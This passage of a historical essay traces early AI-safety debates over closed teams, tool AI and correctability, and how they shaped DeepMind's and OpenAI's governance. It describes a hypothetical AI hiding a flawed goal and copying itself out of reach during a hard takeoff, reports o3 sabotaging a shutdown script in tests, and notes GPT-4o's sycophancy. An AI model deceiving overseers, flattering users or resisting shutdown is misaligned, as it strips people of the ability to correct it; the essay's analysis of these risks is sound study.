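Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. In September 2016, while working at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, he published a summary of his new views, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

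He had once assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts ignored the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to state. He guessed that they had his own argument about tools in mind. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

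Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky a better test of whether AI researchers had hidden counterarguments. He had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, though more carefully stated, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and saw no AI researchers using his argument about tools. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

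He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He also became less insistent on feedback loops after reading about philanthropists and scientists who had achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. He still thought such loops were powerful and that many people concerned about AI undervalued them. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

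This account supports the Institute's claim to have noticed an important problem before most experts did, but it gives much less support to the idea of a closed team. Karnofsky recalled that the staff had seriously considered it possible that they would build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else, and that this was one reason he thought they had an unrealistic view of their abilities. If nobody was an expert on the risks, then to have its design checked, the Institute would have had to gather mathematicians, security researchers and others who each understood part of the problem, and give them time to learn the rest. The outside evaluators who now test AI companies' models did not yet exist.

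Experts' silence can also make an approach look better than it is. Dai later considered the view that Christiano's approach to AI safety was more promising than MIRI's, but worried that it only looked better because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined Christiano's approach but had not written down their criticisms.

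## Could a mistake have been put right afterwards?

However many people check an AI before anyone switches it on, they may miss a mistake. How much that matters depends on whether the mistake can be fixed afterwards, and the two sides disagreed most about this.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky could compromise over secrecy. Hibbard admitted that published code would help malicious builders, and Yudkowsky was willing to publish the field's unsolved problems. They had less room to compromise over whether mistakes could be corrected, because that affected how anyone could learn to build a safe AI. If people can undo errors, they can learn by building early systems, seeing what goes wrong and making better ones. Otherwise, the experiment that reveals an error may also cause a disaster.

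In his answer to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome" if humanity had two hundred years to work on Friendly AI and there was "no penalty for guessing wrong". So he thought people could solve the problem eventually, but doubted they would get more than one attempt.

### Four conditions

People can put an error right only if all of these are true:

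- Somebody notices it.
- The system can still be stopped or changed.
- There is time to do this before the harm is permanent.
- Someone other than the builders is able to act, in case the builders are mistaken or don't want to.

Imagine a company that builds an AI to invent medicines and scores it by how little pain patients report. The designers want it to relieve suffering, but a drug that merely stops people complaining would score just as well. This is what might happen if the AI became superintelligent over ten years, or over a weekend:

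| Condition | Slow takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Doctors find patients walking around on broken legs and saying they feel fine. | The AI works out that people would change its goal if they understood it, so it produces only good medicines for now. |
| The system can be stopped or changed | The company switches it off and retrains it. | It has copied itself to computers the company doesn't know about. |
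| There is time | A few hundred people have taken the drug, and most recover. | By Monday it no longer needs the company. |
| Outsiders can act | A regulator bans the drug, even if the company objects. | The regulator has no idea that anything has changed. |

In the hard takeoff all four conditions fail together, because an AI clever enough to take over in a weekend is probably also clever enough to hide its flaw. A slow takeoff makes each condition more likely to be met but doesn't guarantee any of them. The drug's effects might take twenty years to appear, or hospitals might depend on the AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

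A hard takeoff would also be less dangerous if the AI let people correct it afterwards, but its designers would have to get that feature right the first time. The off switch in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal did not solve this problem, because it worked only before the launch.

### Karnofsky's objection to maximising

Karnofsky's first objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, even after expert review. The Institute itself argued that a small error in the goal would probably be catastrophic. A system that makes one quantity as large as possible has no reason to protect anything the quantity leaves out. If the designers of the medical AI told it to minimise pain and maximise lifespan, but didn't specify that people should be awake, the best way to meet its goal might be to put everybody into a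 long, painless coma.

Karnofsky thought that launching such an AI meant placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without testing the theory first. He concluded that the Institute's work would increase the risk of human extinction if it affected that risk at all, though he thought it much more likely to have no effect.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that able people would miss something nine times out of ten. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is also limited. He also denied relying on proof to guarantee safety. He thought disaster was certain without a proof that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, but that with one the AI only "might work". Most of the safety, in his view, had to come from choosing the right thing to prove.

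Yudkowsky had good reason to question Karnofsky's 90%, which was mostly an intuition, but a much lower figure would still be worrying. If careful review left even a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, most people would want to test the AI on something small before giving it control of the world. Yudkowsky's better answer was that the design could include error detection, as he had tried to do with coherent extrapolated volition. That would help with some mistakes, but nobody had worked out how to build it.

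### Google Maps

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. If users dislike the route, they can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick them into taking the first.

He called this a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent", which acts on its own conclusions. Both begin by calculating which action, *A*, would do most to increase some quantity, *P*, given the available data, *D*. They differ in what happens next:

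- The tool explains *A* to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.
- The agent carries out *A*.

A tool in this sense also differs from an "Oracle AI", which has goals and answers questions because its makers have locked it in a box or made it want to help. Karnofsky's tool would have no goals, so he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. It might still misunderstand a question and answer it badly.

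A tool AI is attractive because people can look at its plan before anything happens. If the medical AI were a tool, it would give its drug to chemists, who could test it on a few volunteers. Karnofsky also thought a tool with general intelligence could help researchers study Friendliness, perhaps so well that earlier theory would become useless. They could use it to test any goal they were considering giving an agent.

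He had discussed the idea in his 2011 conversation with Tallinn, and by 2012 he had heard several objections to it:

- **An AI that improves itself must become an agent.** Karnofsky thought people could run the improvement process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He also expected an AI able to improve itself this way to be useful as a tool already.
- **Collecting data is itself an action, and might be dangerous.** The tool could work with the data it had and explain what else it would like to collect. People could give it more freedom gradually, as they found that each kind of collection was safe.
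- **Somebody will build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals.** Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore Friendliness theory too, since using it would slow them down. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop such people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought a tool would be harder to build safely than it sounded. He had four main arguments.

He began with the tool's explanations. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search through billions of positions. If a superintelligent tool explained why a certain DNA sequence will cure cancer, there may be nobody who could check the answer. Designers could build the tool to favor plans that people understand, but then it might choose a worse plan because it was easier to explain. If they scored it on how good the result was, it might tell the user something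 false that led to a good result. Either way, they would have to define what counts as a good explanation, a problem much like defining a Friendly goal.

The second argument was that a superintelligent tool would have to invent new ways to search for a plan, whereas Google Maps can find a route with standard methods. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20. A tool that did better would have to do original computer science and write its own code, as a researcher does.

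He also denied that software normally waits for approval. Computers rearrange their memory without a user's permission, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the rest. He thought it unfair to blame the Institute for not discussing tools, because many respected people had each suggested their own obvious solution to AI safety, and hardly any of them had suggested this one.

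Finally, he argued that a tool would need much the same experts as an agent. Somebody would have to understand what a human gains by approving a plan and when that approval means very little. He agreed that an AI that did not modify itself would remove one part of the problem.

The argument about ordinary software has held up best. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that tools should be "our default picture" of how AGI would work, but companies now use AI agents widely, including the thousands that help Anthropic to develop its models. Companies had reason to adopt agents even without wanting to rule the world, because an assistant that does the work is more convenient than one that only describes it. Turning a tool into an agent can also be fairly easy. Developers have done it with language models that only answered questions, by connecting them to software that carries out their suggestions.

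The argument about explanations is partly right. People can often test a plan without understanding it, as chemists do with drugs. But a test covers only what its designers think to measure, and some plans can't be tried on a small scale first. If a tool recommended a new world constitution, its users would face much the same problem as they would with an agent.

Karnofsky's case holds up only in a more modest form than he hoped. A pause between making a plan and carrying it out gives people a chance to notice errors, and the need for experts is not an argument against pausing. He was also right that the Institute had published very little on the subject. But a pause helps only to the extent that the person reading the plan can judge it well, and it gives no protection against people who skip it.

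### Learning from early systems

Tools were one way to get experience before the stakes became too high. Gradualists thought ordinary progress would provide that experience anyway. Goertzel, for instance, wanted to learn from artificial toddlers and robot maids. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky suggested that specialised AIs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

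He also doubted that programmers would make an AI clever first and friendly afterwards. He knew no way to measure the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, except by how helpful it was. If programmers count an AI as intelligent only when it does what they want, they may build in good behaviour without a separate theory. This could work while people can judge the results, but an AI that has learned to look helpful would also pass that test.

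Hibbard expected the public to help correct mistakes. In 2003 he predicted that many people would be frightened when machines began to surprise them, and that politicians would then be no more willing to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He added that this depended on having enough time to react.

The Institute expected the decisive error to come during a hard takeoff, when there would be no time to correct it. Goertzel had listed such a takeoff among the premises of the Scary Idea. On the Institute's view, people could learn a good deal about weak systems by working with them, but the first really powerful system would still have to be right.

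Yudkowsky recommended assuming that a superintelligence would have absolute power. He called this a "conservative engineering assumption" because it exposes designs that are safe only while the AI is weak. An engineer might similarly test a bridge with a heavier load than it is likely to carry.

Assuming that the first powerful AI will have absolute power is useful for finding flaws in a design, but it isn't evidence that the AI will have that power. Someone who uses the assumption to reject every experiment is treating a precaution as a prediction. The gradualists made the opposite mistake if they took a long series of harmless errors as a sign that the next one would be harmless too.

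### Cleverer people first

If nobody can undo a mistake, one option is to wait until the builders are less likely to make one. Dai suggested in 2004 that the Institute study ways to raise human intelligence, and he argued for this at greater length in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011).

He thought people were "at best just barely smart enough" to build a dangerous superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if they were also smart enough to build a safe one. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant AI projects until these children were old enough to work on the problem.

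Dai expected the risk of a team building a dangerous AI by accident to follow an upside-down U as the team's intelligence increased. A team with too little ability couldn't build a superintelligence at all, and an extremely able one would be more likely to see the danger and avoid it, so the risk would be greatest in between. If humanity was in that middle range in 2011, a slightly cleverer team might be more dangerous, and only a large increase in intelligence would help.

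He also thought that if the attempt to enhance people went wrong, the future would be more likely to keep some human values. The plan is also slow, which gives everyone else years to notice a problem. But human cloning had serious risks of its own, and one LessWrong commenter warned that it would cause huge numbers of miscarriages and early deaths.

Yudkowsky had objected to the timing long before. In 1998 he told the Extropians list that his own ideas for enhancing intelligence by brain surgery needed years of lead time and worked best if started in infancy, so he expected AI to come first. In a later paper, which Dai quoted in the discussion, he compared creating AI to building a 747, and enhancing human intelligence to inflating a bird to the same size. If AI was easier, he thought, waiting for enhancement "could be fatal". He thought deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help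 in only a small range of circumstances.

His rejection was tentative. He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a Friendly AI first. Dai replied that the range might not be so small. If enhancement and a dangerous AI were about equally difficult but a Friendly AI was much harder, a Friendly AI project would probably fail, and it would also take resources from enhancement and help others build a dangerous AI.

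According to Dai, a colleague named Justin Shovelain had shown about two dozen people a similar argument for enhancement first, and most of them roughly agreed. But it also met several objections:

- Knowledge accumulates, so there may be no fixed level of intelligence below which a task is impossible. One commenter thought that people barely able to invent the windmill might eventually build a space shuttle, provided that their civilisation lasted.
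- Muehlhauser thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they weren't in a race. He was more worried about a lack of philosophical skill, and about enhancement speeding up science in general, including dangerous AI.
- When Dai raised the idea again in 2025, a reader pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety. More of them might simply bring the same result sooner.

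Dai had an answer to the last two. He expected cleverer people to see the dangers more easily and to find safety work less difficult, so they would be less tempted to skip it. That may be true on average, but a few exceptions would be enough to build a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky was right about the timing. Children born in 2012 under Dai's plan would be about 14 now, and AI development has continued in the meantime. But Dai had proposed combining enhancement with a delay in AI, which governments and companies did not impose. His plan needed worldwide restraint for decades, which was probably its greatest weakness.

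### What happened when released systems went wrong

Companies have found and corrected many errors in AI systems that the public was already using. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI said its tests before the release had generally looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

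This is the kind of correction the gradualists expected. Ordinary users noticed a fault that the formal tests had missed, the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the harm was limited enough to leave time for a repair. Only the condition about outsiders was in doubt, because users could complain but couldn't restore the old version themselves.

Four months later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. People who become attached to a system can make it harder to withdraw, even if the system, like GPT-4o, does nothing to prevent its removal.

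The many successful repairs are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Both sides expected that people could fix an AI that couldn't stop them, so these cases don't show which side was right about an AI that could. They do support the gradualists' belief that there would be years of useful, faulty systems to learn from before a superintelligence arrived. Developers can apply that experience to more powerful systems, as long as the errors are similar enough.

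Experiments have shown small signs of AI models resisting shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models some simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. It may only have been trying to finish the problems, since training rewards models for completing tasks. The researchers could see what it had done and were never in danger of losing control. A more capable system might do the same less visibly, whatever its reason.

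There may also be less time to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, people won't have time for "slow trial and error" by default. OpenAI took three days to start reversing an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot flatter its users. That was fast enough for flattery, but in the hard takeoff imagined above, the company would have lost control before the reversal began.

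## How did the arguments shape DeepMind and OpenAI?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Five years later Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI, largely because they did not want DeepMind and its owner, Google, to build AGI first. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that the Singularity Institute's plan to build a world-altering AI had "predictably inspired" both companies to join the race.

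Resemblance alone is poor evidence that the early arguments shaped DeepMind or OpenAI. Anyone who wants to build something dangerous before a rival does may think of a small, secret team, because the Manhattan Project is so famous. An introduction, an investment or an email in which a founder answers a particular argument is better evidence. Such evidence connects both companies to the early debate, but little of it concerns the Institute's plan to build its own AI.

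### Legg, Yudkowsky and Thiel

Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, is the most direct link between these arguments and the company. Legg came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, according to an article that Dai cited. According to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*, his doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. He also argued with Yudkowsky about proofs of friendliness in 2006 and about the dangers of waiting in 2008. He therefore knew the case for a careful private team at first hand and had publicly disagreed with part of it.

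Yudkowsky's talk in 2000 may have passed on his enthusiasm for AGI to Legg, but probably not a warning, because Yudkowsky still believed then that a more intelligent machine would be a more moral one. Legg certainly feared AGI by the time he argued with Yudkowsky in 2008.

DeepMind's first money came through the same people. According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced both men to Peter Thiel, who already supported the Institute, and Thiel invested. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay about how to build AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article about who controls the company, reports that he stalled partway through his first sentence before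 saying "AGI".

Yudkowsky helped another AGI company, DeepMind, find an investor, which is odd given how much he feared careless builders. Dai looked online for his reasons and found none. Yudkowsky may have thought that DeepMind was unlikely to succeed, or that a company with Legg in it would at least take the danger seriously, but both are guesses.

A commenter who replied to Dai distinguished the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI from its efforts to publicize that superintelligence was possible and enormously important. The talk and the introduction were part of the publicity, and Yudkowsky could have done both without planning to build an AI. The commenter doubted that Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat the Institute, and guessed that he saw the Institute as a safety group that would never build anything powerful. The commenter had not been around at the time and was partly playing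 devil's advocate, but the guess fits the fact that DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

If the commenter is right, the Institute helped create a competitor mainly by drawing attention to AGI. Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard. Keeping the Institute's designs secret would not have prevented it.

### One team in a secluded place

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis and his colleagues for the book. *Book review*, a forum post, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. A singleton here means a single project with no serious rivals. Hassabis imagined gathering "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center" to create a safe superintelligence, and the idea came up in conversation from time to time.

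This is very close to a closed team. According to Mallaby, it combined the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico with the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to save humanity. Hassabis identified strongly with the boy. The passage is good evidence that Hassabis wanted a closed final stage, but rather weak evidence that he got the idea from Yudkowsky. Legg could have introduced the idea, but Hassabis would have known about the Manhattan Project without him.

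Yudkowsky expected a small group to overtake everybody else, whereas Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers together on one team, which would leave hardly anybody to overtake. Hassabis's plan partly answers Hanson's objection that a small project cannot outpace the rest of the world, but it would work only if the best developers and the people who pay them all agreed on who was in charge.

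Hassabis also hoped that an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would oversee the final steps to AGI, according to *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book. Unlike the secluded research centre, such a body would have given people outside the company a say.

### The sale to Google

Hassabis himself helped spread the alarm about AI. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, describes his visit to Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way of monitoring it.

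A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. *Book review* suggests this may have helped prompt Google to buy the company in 2014. By then DeepMind was short of money. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

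The sale fits Hibbard's 2003 warning that the owners of the computers would make the decisions. Hassabis gave up a good deal of control to get the computers he needed, though there is no sign that he had read Hibbard.

DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control by agreement with Google. According to *Machine learning*, an Economist item about the sale, they asked Google to set up an "ethics board" to consider how it should use machine learning in its products. Hodson reported on further safeguards, and Futurism's summary of his article said that the safeguards and review boards from the time of the sale might leave AGI in the hands of Hassabis and his team, rather than let it become just another Google technology.

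These arrangements could serve two different purposes. An independent board that could tell DeepMind to stop would provide external review. A board that kept AGI away from Google would protect the team from its owner but place no check on the team itself. It would make DeepMind more like the Institute's closed team, with Google paying for the computers.

Musk and Reid Hoffman, another technology investor, heard about DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, held at Musk's company SpaceX. Both then supported OpenAI. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he thought they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk had another source for the idea of a rival project, because Altman proposed one to him in May 2015. Still, the episode points to a practical problem with external review. People who know enough to judge an AGI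 project, and are powerful enough to stand up to it, may also be able to start one.

DeepMind's later attempts at independence went badly. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager for Google to agree to an ethics and safety board. DeepMind also created an independent review panel for its health work, and The Wire lists that panel among the failed governance experiments in Mallaby's book. DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

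In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A Google spokesperson called this an expanded role, with more time for science and long-term strategy. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), however, three DeepMind engineers said that Google had not appointed a new chief executive and was absorbing part of the laboratory. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The engineers spoke anonymously, but their account agrees with the earlier reports.

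Hassabis now supports a different kind of check, an outside standards body that would evaluate AI models, rather than a secluded group of scientists who would judge their own work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of MIRI that Hassabis has no plan for what to do once the body finds a model is dangerous.

### Altman's Manhattan Project

The evidence about OpenAI is better because the founders' emails became public, some through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and some through OpenAI's blog posts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces some of them from public records.

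On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, but the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful start-up.

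A month later Altman added that the project would begin with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI. It would use the AI for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future because it spread power widely. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern the foundation that owned the technology. If it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, these five would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

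This plan combined parts of both sides of the debate. It aimed to spread the benefits of AI, but a small team would build it and five rich men would settle the difficult questions. They would have had the same legitimacy problem as the Institute, because nobody outside the group had chosen them. Altman did say that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, which was closer to Hibbard's position.

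Altman's first argument was that somebody was going to build AI anyway, so it should be somebody good. Legg had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008. But the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* mention neither Yudkowsky nor the Institute, and the argument is obvious enough that Altman could have thought of it himself. The best evidence that he knew the safety literature is that he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015.

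OpenAI's founders never planned to publish everything. In June Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to release as open source. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he planned to mention it in the researchers' contracts. At that stage the board was to be Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders, so the rule would have constrained individual researchers but not the founders.

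### What "open" meant at the launch

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs three days before OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015. Musk wanted AI to be an extension of "all individual human wills" and to develop towards "the future desired by the sum of humanity". This closely resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, though there is no evidence that Musk had it in mind. He did not say how an AI would find out what humanity desired. Altman's version dropped the phrase about the sum of humanity and said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

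The published announcement kept the idea of AI as an extension of individual human wills, and said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. Recruitment was an important reason for this. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". Brockman hoped that researchers would see OpenAI as a neutral group that wanted humanity to win, whichever company or laboratory did the work.

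The other reason was fear of DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. So the idea of a singleton shaped OpenAI, because Musk knew of DeepMind's version and wanted to prevent it. This is better documented than any link between OpenAI and the Institute's plan, although the description of DeepMind's philosophy comes from Musk, who was not a neutral witness.

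### Sutskever's reply to Scott Alexander

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, the essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released email sent Musk a link to it. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

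Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

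This exchange is the clearest documented link between the early debate and a major AI laboratory. A founder read an essay arguing against openness and accepted its main argument in writing. The exchange shows that at least two of the founders regarded openness as temporary three weeks after OpenAI's launch. It does not show that the essay changed OpenAI's policy, because Altman had proposed an exception for dangerous technology six weeks before the exchange.

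They did not keep this entirely to themselves. In March a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He also hoped that many AIs with roughly equal abilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

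Competition, as well as safety, gave OpenAI reasons to become less open. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and predicted that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to get what OpenAI developed. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, Musk's car company, warned that Google could easily copy anything OpenAI published and run it on far more computers. If OpenAI could not compete seriously, he thought, open research might make things worse by helping Google "for free".

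Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, also had practical reasons for a private team before he had safety reasons. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters most when a laboratory stops publishing, because safety, theft and competition are all reasons to stop.

### Hibbard, Krakovna and Bostrom

Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016 by asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good. Readers of the essay know because Alexander tells them, but the public would have only Dr. Good's word for it. Hibbard wanted public opinion to be so strongly against large secret projects that the best developers would refuse to work on them. He thought this was already happening, and cited DeepMind, which had published some of its work as open source.

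Hibbard also disagreed with part of OpenAI's case. Brockman hoped for many AIs of about equal power, but Hibbard expected only a few large ones. Their owners would use intelligence to make money and use the money to buy more intelligence, so latecomers would fall further behind. He thought this made openness more important. He most feared that these few systems would influence people through ordinary conversation and subtle peer pressure, much as advertisers already did, until their owners controlled society. He thought people could resist if they could see what the systems were for. He did not trust regulation alone, because AI is so complicated that the companies might capture their regulators.

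One of his arguments against a fast takeoff came from biology. The network of a mammal's brain keeps a diameter of about 2.6 connections across a ten-thousandfold range of brain sizes because larger brains have more connections per neuron. An AI that grew explosively might therefore need its connections to grow even faster. This argument matters only if AI has to grow the way brains do, which nobody had shown.

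By that summer the essay and the launch had started a wider discussion. In *Clopen AI*, a short piece for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She reported disagreement even within the AI safety community, and thought many people were right to fear a concentration of power over AGI and its values.

Bostrom gave the most careful answer, in a 2016 report and a 2017 journal article. He thought that more openness would mostly be good for society in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He found the longer-term effects harder to judge, and whether they were good might depend on whether one wanted to help people now alive or to improve the whole future. Someone who is old or ill might reasonably want AI to arrive soon, even at some extra risk, while someone who cares mainly about future generations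 would accept a delay for a small gain in safety. He worried that openness would make the race between developers closer at the time advanced AI arrived.

This is close to Sutskever's policy of publishing now and closing later, but Sutskever wrote his email before the report came out, so he cannot have got the policy from the published version. Bostrom also does not fully support the policy, because he made an exception for safety measures. Sutskever did not specify in his email whether "less open" meant keeping training methods secret while publishing safety work, or publishing neither.

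Alexander later saw more merit in openness than his 2015 essay suggests. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that only open weights let users truly own an AI, and that they might one day determine whether people are free farmers or "corporate serfs". He still worried that open weights make it impossible to keep AI away from criminals.

### Who would control OpenAI?

In 2017 OpenAI's founders faced the old question about ego in practice. They had concluded that OpenAI needed far more computers than donations were likely to pay for. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI might eventually require up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders began to plan a for-profit company, so they had to decide who would run it.

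Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to give Musk close to full control for the first two or three years. Musk called the list of questions "very annoying".

In September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. His four seats would initially carry 57% of the votes, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He said that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. At sixteen, his share would fall to 25%.

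The weak point was the rule for adding board members. Under Musk's terms, each new member needed the approval of all but one of the existing members, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk's four appointees followed his wishes, he could have kept control for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to give it up, but the others would have had to trust him to do so.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had shown during the negotiations how much control mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it would therefore be wrong to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

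They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of money had influenced their own decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. They had also not thought seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because it seemed "so hubristic". Yudkowsky had confessed in 2008 that he once had no real sense that he could fail. Like him, the founders of OpenAI had put off thinking about the most dangerous outcome.

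Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would not provide "free funding for you to create a startup". After further discussion of a link with Tesla, he left the board in February 2018.

The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about ego. Den Otter had told the Extropians that he trusted no one with that much power, and the four people in this dispute, who had started a project to prevent a dictatorship, could not trust one another with it after less than two years. A team chosen for its good intentions can evidently have this problem, since none of the four seems to have been a villain, yet Brockman and Sutskever admitted that ordinary ambition and money had affected their judgement.

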